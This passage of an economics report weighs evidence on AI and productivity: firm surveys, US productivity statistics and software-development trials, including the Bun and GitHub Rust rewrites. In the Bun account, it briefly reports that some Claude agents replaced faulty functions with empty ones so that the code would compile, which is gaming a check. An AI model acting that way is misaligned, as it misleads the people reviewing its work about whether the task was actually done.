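| Both together | $200 million | $200 million | 0 |

Economists call this business stealing. A researcher who compared the two insurers would find that the one using AI had pulled about 10% ahead, although the industry as a whole had gained nothing. A survey would also show a gain. The first insurer's finance chief would report that AI had raised revenue by 5%. The second, whose firm doesn't use AI, might blame a bad year and report no effect from AI. Their answers would average to a gain of 2.5%.

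This possibility matters especially for the survey of finance chiefs, where AI's gains came largely from new products and reaching customers. Some of that revenue is surely new business. A better product can be worth more to customers, and a small firm may find buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing. But the survey has no information on what competitors lost. Baslandze and colleagues also acknowledge that revenue per worker can rise because a firm charges a higher markup, which transfers money from customers to the firm without producing anything more.

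None of these studies measures how much of the gain came at other firms' expense. National statistics are less vulnerable to this problem, because when one American firm takes business from another, the gain and loss cancel out in the total. But if customers stay with the firms that use AI, taking business from competitors could restructure an industry without making it more productive.

### New tools in existing jobs

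The history of electric motors suggests that large gains come after firms redesign their work. So far there is much more evidence of firms adding AI to existing jobs than of firms redesigning them.

The most detailed record of what employees do with AI comes from OpenAI's data. Chatterji and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees and paid contractors, linked 17 million messages to users' job titles at 1,764 organisations. Six months after an organisation bought ChatGPT Enterprise, more than half of its active users wrote documents with it in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical computer work. Large shares also used it to draft messages, look up facts, do research or plan. People in every kind of job used it for similar core tasks, and no single process dominated. Early-career workers used it most, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

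The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at firms that already had it in June. Part of this increase could come from models that write longer answers, since growth sped up at old and new customers at the same time in early 2026. The researchers did not measure productivity or whether firms had changed their routines, and they warn against equating rapid adoption with "immediate productivity transformation".

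*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) examines whether generative AI has changed workers' tasks, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. About 12% used generative AI in their jobs. Workers who use AI might be in jobs that are changing anyway, so Henseke compared similar occupations in countries with higher and lower adoption. He found no clear evidence that workers in high-adoption countries were more likely to say new technology had removed or added tasks, but with so few users, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

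Henseke cites other research with similar findings. In an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, office workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, spent less time on email but did the same number and mix of tasks as before. In a Danish study, about 8% of people who used chatbots at work said AI had given them new tasks. The share was 17% at workplaces where the employer promoted AI, which suggests that whether AI creates new tasks depends partly on what managers do.

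### Results from before the agents of late 2026

Executives answered both large surveys around the end of 2025, the study of investor calls ends in the same quarter, and the ChatGPT data end in March 2026. At that time most people at work used AI by typing a question and reading the reply, which limited the benefit to the few hours a week they spent doing it. An agent can work unattended for hours, so hours of human use are no longer a good guide to how much work AI does. The small effects executives reported for 2022–25 are therefore good evidence about chatbots and earlier AI but poor evidence about the effects of agents in 2027.

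### Signs of restructuring at ordinary firms

The clearest change is that many firms now rent AI from outside suppliers. They spend a few hundred dollars per employee a year on it, which is too little to count as restructuring. There is little evidence that it has replaced services they used to buy or work they used to do themselves.

Changes in the kinds of work people do are still mostly forecasts. Finance chiefs expect routine clerical workers' share of their staff to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, partly offset by a rise in the share of technical workers. They mentioned AI replacing office and administrative work about twice as often as improving it, but for most other occupations they mentioned improvement more often.

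The studies do not directly measure how firms divide income between labour and capital. European adopters paid higher wages, but their output per worker rose too, so labour's share could have moved either way. Employment was almost unchanged, so there is no reason to expect an effect yet on wage taxes or the institutions they fund.

AI adoption has not visibly changed which firms lead, either. If anything, adoption favours firms that are already ahead, since large and productive companies were more likely to adopt AI and the European gains went mostly to medium-sized and large firms. But all of these samples consist of existing firms, so a new company taking their customers would appear only as lost revenue at those firms.

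## US national productivity since 2022

Output per hour in American business has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. National figures include new companies, which the surveys of firms miss, but they also reflect other changes in those years, including the recovery from the pandemic and a rush to build data centres.

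### The size of the pickup

The usual official measure of labour productivity covers nonfarm business, which produces about 76% of GDP. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity in this sector grew by 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and by 2.1% a year from then to mid-2026. The later rate matches the average since 1947.

The pickup looks larger to economists who leave out the pandemic, when productivity jumped and then fell back. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), thinks most of that swing was spurious. For example, when restaurants closed in 2020, average output per hour rose because restaurant workers, who produce less per hour than most people, dropped out of the average. Syverson puts growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP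 per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Çakır Melek and Miller's (2026) analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that US productivity growth rose from 1.2% a year in 2010–19 to 2.5% between late 2022 and mid-2025. The pickup is between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on the years compared.

### Why single quarters are unreliable

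On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (*News Releases*) and by 2.1% over the previous four quarters (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December it raised these estimates to 4.9% and 2.4% (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026).

An annualised rate is the growth a full year would bring if every quarter grew as fast as the one measured. An annualised rate of 4.9% means output per hour rose by 1.2% in three months, and a rate of 3.6% means it rose by 0.9%. A correction of 0.3 percentage points to quarterly growth therefore changed the headline rate by 1.3 percentage points.

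Such corrections are common. The table combines figures from the Bureau with reports by RTTNews (2026), Quartz (2026) and Reuters.

| Quarter | First estimate, annualised | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter, even after the corrections. It fell from 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8% two quarters later, a drop that changes in AI's usefulness don't plausibly explain. Growth over four quarters is much steadier. In the business sector, which includes farms, it stayed between 2.0% and 3.3% from early 2024 to mid-2026.

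Revisions can also change estimates of productivity growth for whole years. Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Fed, recalls in *The AI Moment* that official figures in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in productivity growth, and that later versions showed it had begun before 1995. She adds that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the early figures because they did not fit the surge of investment in information technology, and found support in what executives told him. Greenspan turned out to be right, but that does not show that executives are right about AI today.

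### More capital, more skilled workers or better methods

Growth accounting divides growth in output per hour into capital deepening, labour quality and TFP. Labour quality is the average skill of an hour of work. The Bureau estimates it from workers' age, education and sex, giving more weight to higher-paid groups.

With labour quality included, growth in labour productivity is approximately

growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of income × growth in labour quality)

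Suppose capital's share is 0.4, labour's share is 0.6 and capital per hour grows by 3% a year. Capital deepening then adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points to productivity growth. If labour quality grows by 0.5% a year, it adds another 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. If output per hour grows by 2.2%, the remaining 0.7 points are TFP growth.

The latest official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The last row is the difference between the first two.

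| Average growth per year, US private nonfarm business | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Remainder (capital deepening and labour quality) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In 2025 capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth and labour quality contributed 0.4 (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). TFP growth fell by almost half that year, while more businesses adopted AI and companies invested heavily in it. The Indeed Hiring Lab notes that investment in software, which the Bureau treats as a proxy for AI adoption, grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024. Workers may therefore be producing more per hour mainly because they have more software and equipment, and to a lesser extent because firms have found better ways to use them.

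One year of TFP growth is not much better evidence than one quarter of labour productivity growth. Annual TFP growth from 2021 to 2025 was 3.9%, −1.1%, 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8%, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. Growth averaged 0.7% over 2022–25, hardly above the pre-pandemic rate, but 1.3% over 2023–25. The 2025 figure is also preliminary. The Bureau calculated it from six broad types of capital and will later recalculate it using 90.

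### The pickup began before most firms used AI

Syverson dates the productivity acceleration to mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and more than a year later, under 4% of businesses used AI by the Census Bureau's strict early definition. But Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic receded, which could have moved workers into more productive firms.

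In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think large and lasting effects are likely later, so their disagreement with more optimistic economists is about the years up to 2026.

The faster productivity growth began in 2022, too early for AI to have caused it, but AI could be a reason it has continued. The original cause may have faded as AI's effect grew. Syverson considers this possible, and thinks AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the faster growth lasts.

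### Did employers shed surplus staff?

The most detailed argument against an AI effect is in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by its economist Philip Luck. Luck argues that employers kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later reduced the surplus.

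Suppose a car insurer kept 1,000 claims handlers through the pandemic with only enough work for 950. If 50 leave and the insurer does not replace them, the rest settle the same number of claims, and output per hour rises by about 5% without any new technology. The insurer cannot repeat this gain because it has no surplus handlers left.

Luck tested the idea by comparing industries. He tried six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. None predicted which industries had slower growth in hours worked after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. The amount of surplus labour an industry had kept did predict the slowdown in hours, even after he controlled for AI exposure.

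He also cites a San Francisco Fed version of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

Luck's account of the whole economy is less convincing than his comparison of industries. He finds that output growth has barely changed since 2013–19, while annual growth in labour input has fallen by about 1.3 percentage points. But hours grew unusually fast in 2013–19 because employers were still rehiring after the 2008–09 recession. The Bureau's comparison with the whole of 2007–19 gives the opposite result. Output growth rose from 2.1% to 2.7% a year, while growth in hours barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.5%. That comparison is also biased, because the earlier period includes a deep recession.

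Employers probably raised productivity in 2022–24 by shedding surplus staff from 2021, but this probably explains much less of the growth in 2026. Most employers would have dealt with the surplus by then, yet productivity still grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter.

### Which industries sped up

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller looked for this pattern by dividing national productivity growth into each industry's contribution, which depends on the industry's size and how fast its productivity grows.

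They found that a few industries accounted for most of the growth. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed most, as they had before the pandemic, but their contributions nearly doubled on average. The weakest industries, which together make up about 64% of the economy, added nothing overall because declines in some cancelled out gains in others.

Productivity grew about 2 percentage points faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounts for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but only about 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution changed after the pandemic. Manufacturing's contribution, for instance, rose more than that of the information industry, which uses far more AI.

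The two results can both be true because industries differ in size. An industry that makes up 3% of the economy and whose growth rises by 4 percentage points adds 0.12 points to national growth, while one that makes up 10% and whose growth rises by 1.5 points adds 0.15. AI could have a large effect on a small industry and still be hard to see in the national total.

Another reason for the difference is that the information industry's productivity was already growing fast before ChatGPT, so a comparison of growth rates since 2023 would link its AI use with fast growth even if AI had changed nothing. Comparing each industry with its own past is a fairer test, and it gives weaker results. Luck found no link. Syverson compared each sector's contribution in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19 and found a positive link with AI use that could be due to chance. The link is more than twice as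 strong without retail, which uses little AI but accelerated a great deal, though Syverson warns that there is little justification for leaving out an inconvenient sector.

The same difficulty arises with wholesaling and retailing, where productivity rose by 4.4% and 2.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Targeted News Service reports that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries that year. The largest rise was in wholesaling, not in any of the three sectors that use AI most (information, finance and professional services).

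### How much AI could have added

The best evidence on the other side also comes from those three sectors. In *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, an analysis for the Dallas Fed, Davis calculates that their output per hour has grown 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. The three sectors account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the national productivity gain.

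These figures allow a rough upper estimate of AI's contribution. National productivity grew by 2.4% a year over the period, and the three sectors supplied about 0.96 percentage points of that (40% × 2.4). If they had grown at 1.7%, like the other sectors, they would have supplied about 0.44 points, roughly half a point a year less. Attributing the whole difference to AI probably overstates its effect, because information and professional services were already among the largest contributors before the pandemic. But the estimate leaves out any gains from AI in other industries.

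Executives in the four-country survey reported a much lower figure, an average gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 points a year. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the J-curve study, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that gains from AI were becoming visible. He put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The official figure, published later, was 2.1%, which removes much of the increase he cited.

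Most of this evidence is consistent with AI adding between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. AI would account for a large part of the pickup since 2022 if the true figure is near 0.5, but very little of it if the figure is near 0.1.

Some of AI's contribution to productivity may come from building data centres rather than from using AI at work. Building them takes a great deal of capital and relatively few hours of work, so the construction boom raises average output per hour. *Productivity Bite* (incprodmonitor) suggests that this investment may so far have raised measured productivity more than changes in the workplace have. These gains would stop growing once companies stopped increasing their spending.

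### The comparison with Europe

European firms can buy the same AI models as American firms but use them less, which makes Europe a useful comparison. Davis measures use by the number of conversations with Claude per working-age person. In late 2025, use in the United States was 3.69 times the world average, compared with 1.85 times in the European Union.

Davis found no link between a sector's AI exposure and its recent productivity growth in the EU as a whole, but the link was stronger in the European countries that used Claude more. In Germany and Spain, which use it relatively little, productivity in the exposed sectors grew slowly. The United States fits the same pattern, with high use and fast growth in exposed sectors.

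This is better evidence than the American figures alone. If finance and software firms everywhere had sped up for some reason unrelated to AI, Germany's should have sped up too. However, the comparison covers only a few countries, and use of one company's product may not represent AI use in general. Davis calls the result a correlation, and countries that use Claude heavily may also have more modern software industries or a faster recovery in demand.

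### Benefits that the statistics miss

The productivity figures leave out some of what AI does. Suppose a driver uses a free chatbot to write an appeal against an insurer's decision instead of paying a lawyer $200. The driver is $200 better off, but GDP is $200 lower, because it includes lawyers' fees and excludes work people do for themselves.

Quality improvements are also easy to miss. If the insurer settles claims in a day instead of a week and charges the same premium, statisticians will probably record no increase in output. The same happens when an AI company improves its model without changing the subscription price, unless statisticians estimate how much better the new model is and count the improvement as a fall in price.

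The official measure of business productivity also excludes government and nonprofit institutions. If AI saved time in public schools and nonprofit hospitals, none of the gain would appear in that measure.

The most important omission from the official figures for firms is complementary investment, the training and redesign behind the productivity J-curve. If this uncounted investment rose from 1% to 2% of output over four years, the official figures would understate productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is large compared with the pickup in growth.

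Syverson warns that, because of the J-curve, weak official productivity growth would not prove that AI was having no effect. For some earlier technologies, official figures understated productivity for well over a decade. The warning is fair, but it makes the optimistic view hard to disprove, since its supporters can attribute fast growth to AI and slow growth to investment in it. They need direct evidence of the hidden investment, such as records of the hours staff spend redesigning work.

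### Evidence that would identify the cause

The competing explanations lead to different predictions about where productivity should speed up and how long the faster growth should last.

| Cause of the pickup | Where growth should be fastest | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| AI use at work | Heavy users of AI, compared with their own past | Growth lasts, and later adopters speed up too |
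| Release of surplus labour | Industries that kept the most surplus staff in 2020–21 | Growth slows once the surplus has gone |
| Data-centre building | Firms that build, equip and rent out data centres | Growth slows when investment levels off |
| More new firms and job changes | Industries where the most workers changed employer | Growth slows if people change jobs less |

If productivity growth sped up in 2025 in industries that adopted AI in 2023, and in 2027 in industries that adopted it in 2025, the timing would be especially persuasive evidence that AI was the cause, because few other explanations would fit. The same would be true if growth sped up in one country after another, for example in the United States and then, after a delay, in Germany. So far there is little sign of gains spreading this way. Davis finds that outside the three most exposed sectors, American productivity growth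 has been declining since it peaked in 2023.

If AI is raising productivity, total factor productivity should also rise after adjusting for how hard firms are working their staff and equipment, and total output should rise along with output per hour. Output did rise in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annualised 4.3%, but two or three years of such growth would be much stronger evidence. Researchers will need data on narrower industries, because with only about twenty broad sectors, one unusual sector such as retail can determine the result.

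### Productivity and the five signs

The national figures show a moderate productivity gain, but how much of it came from AI is uncertain. They cannot show whether different firms now lead their industries, whether firms buy more services from others, or whether the mix of occupations has changed. Çakır Melek and Miller found that growth was concentrated in some industries, but retail could contribute a great deal to growth whether or not its leading firms changed.

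One of the five signs does appear in the same official release. Workers received 52.9% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The decline started long before generative AI, so the record low alone is not evidence of an AI effect.

Public institutions have not yet changed, but official budget forecasts already depend on AI. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office assumed for the first time that AI would raise productivity. The office's rule is that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth is worth about $300 billion to the federal budget over ten years. Luck uses this rule to estimate that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more if the recent productivity pickup turned out to be temporary.

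## Software development, an early and heavy user of AI

Software developers use AI heavily, while most firms still use it too lightly for anyone to separate its effect from other changes since 2022. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all American businesses, so effects that may later reach other industries should appear in software first.

Programming suits AI unusually well because the work is already digital and a computer can check much of it. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, rejects some mistakes. Developers also write tests that run a program and compare its results with the right answers. An AI system can therefore check its code and try again if it fails, without waiting for a person. Companies that make AI also write a great deal of software, so they find their models' weaknesses in their own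 work and benefit directly from fixing them.

AI developers have concentrated on software development. Imas summarises a study by Wang and colleagues, who matched 43 tests of AI agents to American occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of employment but dominate the tests, while management accounts for 1.4% of the coverage and legal work for 0.3%. Software is therefore a favourable case as well as an early one. Programmers can also run code to check whether it works, whereas a claims handler has no similar test of whether a settlement was fair.

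### Trials with programmers

The early experiments studied code completion, in which a tool suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. In 2023, Peng and colleagues found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, one such tool, finished a small web server 55.8% faster. Cui and colleagues later combined three trials covering nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program. But the success rate of builds, which are attempts to assemble the changed program, fell by 5.5 percentage points.

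METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got a very different result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source programs they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

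These results are now dated. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as programmers were starting to use coding agents, which edit files, run tests and correct their own errors (METR, 2026). The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| METR experiment | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
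| Late 2025, developers from the first experiment | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates could be due to chance, and METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

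Holding back a few tasks from an experiment can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

However, 66% would overstate the employer's gain. Without AI, the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either long task, because the results were not worth that much time. In that case, AI adds only the value of the two finished tasks, which may be far less than the pay for 36 hours of work.

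Technical workers make a similar distinction between speed and value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates were that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even those estimates may be too high. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI than without it. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

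METR (2026) also tried a method that does not depend on workers' opinions. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The tasks would have taken an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

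By early 2026, AI was very probably making most developers who chose to use it faster, but it probably raised the value of their work less than their speed. None of these studies covers the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The largest gains on record come from translating existing programs into another programming language. Companies used to avoid this because it took years and gave customers nothing new.

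Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, moved the whole program to Rust in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

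Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Anthropic's model Claude. He tried the rules on 3 files before applying them to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies received only the proposed change, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

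The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner used as a list of jobs for the agents. Some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones to make the code compile, so Sumner had to change their instructions. The agents then worked through the failing tests. Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the new version had to pass the same tests as the old one. It passed them on all six types of computer that Bun supports, 11 days after the work began.

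The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. But he says Bun would never have spent that year on a rewrite, and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The project therefore delivered an improvement that had previously cost too much, rather than saving three salaries.

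### GitHub's rebuild of its agent software

GitHub, a Microsoft company that stores and manages code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. In the company's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
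|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines in the old version | More than 800,000 lines in the new version |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) says the AI bill does not include about three weeks of Toub's time. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. No human read all 800,000 lines of code.

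GitHub took longer than Bun partly because it kept its product running throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the engineers replaced the old code through 128 pull requests while still releasing new versions. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new software ran at least three times as fast as the old.

### Why these projects are poor guides to other work

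In a rewrite, the old program is a complete description of what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites easier for agents than new products, where nobody can test in advance whether a feature should exist. However, agents tend to miss behaviour that the old program had but nobody had written down. Bun's rewrite introduced 19 known faults, mostly where code that looked the same in the old and new languages did different things.

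AI can also write new products. OpenAI describes one that three engineers started from an empty folder and built by directing its agent, Codex. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and the engineers had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lines of code measure effort better than usefulness, though, and a program that does the same job in half as many lines is usually better.

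Finishing the code was also a small part of getting the Rust version of Bun to users. Bun (2026) released the first stable Rust version on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner added the new code to the main program. That release also included many new features, so the rewrite did not cause all of the delay. But Sumner had promised the release for 7 July and then postponed it several times (Piirainen, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*).

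The full cost is uncertain for the same reason. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the $165,000 does not appear to include the computers that ran the tests, or the Anthropic employees and agents who kept working on the code after May. If that work cost $10,000 a day, he calculates, the total was approaching $800,000 by late July. The daily figure is his guess, and some of the later work would have happened anyway. For comparison, three engineers at $250,000 each would cost $750,000 a year. The rewrite clearly saved time, but whether it saved money depends on costs that Anthropic has not published.

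The published cases are also mostly successes from companies that sell AI for programming. A firm that spends $100,000 on a rewrite and abandons it has little reason to announce it. Lockwood notes that two earlier showcase projects, a compiler that Anthropic's AI wrote and a web browser from the coding company Cursor, had not been updated for months. We cannot calculate the average return on such projects without a count of failed attempts. No program from 2026 is old enough to show what AI-written code costs to maintain over a decade.

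### Productivity, jobs and prices in the industry

The official category closest to the software industry is the information sector, which also includes broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compares this sector with the whole economy.

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
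|---|---|---|
| Average per year, 2010–26 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |

The information sector's growth rate rose by 6 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for the whole economy. But both grew about 1.8 times as fast as their own averages. The sector normally grows quickly, and its growth may rise more than the economy's in good years and fall more in bad ones.

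The 13.7% is a poor measure of how much AI helps programmers. A data centre produces a lot of revenue with few employees, so output per worker rises when the sector rents out more computing power, even if no programmer works any faster. Many programmers work outside the sector, for banks, shops and insurers, and official statistics classify companies that write custom software as professional services. The figure is good evidence that the sector is booming, but weaker evidence that AI use is the reason.

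The effect on programmers' jobs, as on claims handlers' jobs, depends on how much demand grows when the price falls, and demand for software seems to grow a lot. Bun and GitHub both did work that would not otherwise have been done, and Engineer's Codex describes long lists of small bugs and annoyances that companies can now afford to fix. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo and colleagues found that, up to mid-2026, AI's effects on the labour market were small and mixed, although it had some effect on early-career workers, including junior developers.

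The volume of software is hard to measure. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits, or saved changes, on GitHub at about 4%. That is a lot for one product a year after its launch, but a commit can be anything from a corrected comma to a new feature. National accounts may undercount software because they value programs that a firm writes for itself at what they cost to produce. If the cost of writing a program falls by 80%, it may count for only a fifth as much investment unless statisticians adjust for the lower price.

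Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, although they should fall if sellers are passing savings from cheaper programming on to customers. Part of the reason may be that sellers have added AI features, which, unlike ordinary software, cost money to run each time someone uses them. Writing code may also be too small a share of a seller's costs, compared with marketing, support and security, to affect prices much. Customers who find it hard to switch will pay more even when the seller's costs fall.

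### Building software instead of buying it

A car insurer usually rents its claims software from a specialist supplier. If AI can write a replacement cheaply, the insurer could build its own, and work would move from the supplier to the insurer. If many firms did the same, it would change what firms do themselves and what they buy, which is one of the five signs of restructuring.

The insurer has to compare the subscription with the cost of writing the software and then keeping it secure and up to date. The time it needs to recover its money is

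years to recover the cost = cost of writing ÷ (annual subscription − annual upkeep)

Suppose the subscription costs $300,000 a year.

| | Without AI | AI makes writing cheaper | AI makes writing and upkeep cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Annual upkeep | $280,000 | $280,000 | $100,000 |
| Years to recover the cost | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Even with a tenfold fall in the cost of writing the program, an insurer would need ten years to get its money back, and few would wait that long. Building makes financial sense only if upkeep also becomes much cheaper, and the rewrites of 2026 provide the least evidence about upkeep.

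The insurer also has less to work with than Sumner. It can see what its supplier's product does, but it lacks the supplier's code and tests, which contain years of knowledge about what goes wrong. Its staff may not be programmers either. O'Reilly describes an experiment by Harvard Business School researchers in which 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their field. They came up with ideas as well as anyone, but those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse than specialists at carrying it out.

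Some technology companies have begun to depend less on shared software. The online shopping company Shopify is leaving React Native, a free framework that lets one set of code serve both iPhones and Android phones, and will maintain separate code for each. Engineer's Codex reports that Shopify rebuilt one of its apps in 12 weeks with a core team of six engineers. However, Shopify was already writing its own apps, and with hundreds of programmers it is not a typical software customer.

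Anthropic, by contrast, bought the company that made Bun, the software Claude Code ran on, instead of having Claude write a replacement. The purchase gave it the test suite and the engineers who understood the program, which made the rewrite possible five months later.

Rising software prices are weak evidence that customers are not leaving in large numbers. Sellers losing many customers would normally offer discounts, but they may also raise prices for the customers who cannot leave. Share prices are also weak evidence because they reflect what investors expect over many years. The most useful figures would be the share of customers who cancel a subscription and replace it with their own software, and the share of those replacements still in daily use a year later. The many small AI tools that employees build would matter only if their employers then stopped paying for something else.

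For now, firms will more likely build small programs they could never have justified buying and keep renting the systems their business depends on. That would raise productivity without taking much business from established sellers.

### Where the work goes when code is cheap

Imas observes that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. Once writing code is quick, these slower tasks become the bottlenecks.

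Bun's project developed a backlog of pull requests. On 9 July 2026, Lockwood counted 1,277 from Bun's automated account that were waiting for a decision. By 27 July there were 2,475. He calculated that running the tests for all of them, one after another, would take 86 days. Shortly before the August release, according to Piirainen, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors.

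Testing has become a constraint elsewhere too. O'Reilly reports that the share of builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, and that less code is reaching the programs customers use even though developers are producing more. Successful builds also fell in the earlier company trials.

Companies can use AI to review code as well as to write it. The reviewing copies of Claude caught serious memory errors in Bun that the compiler had missed. After the rewrite, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up software that feeds random input to parts of Bun all day. When this finds a bug, an agent proposes a fix and a person reviews it. So AI can relieve some of the pressure on reviewers, but a company still has to decide how much unread code to trust. It may accept a great deal for a web page that displays opening hours, while an insurer whose software makes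 payments has more to lose.

Human reviewers also need to understand code, and relying on AI can keep them from learning to. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Imas describes, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. The group with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, versus 67% for the group without it, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

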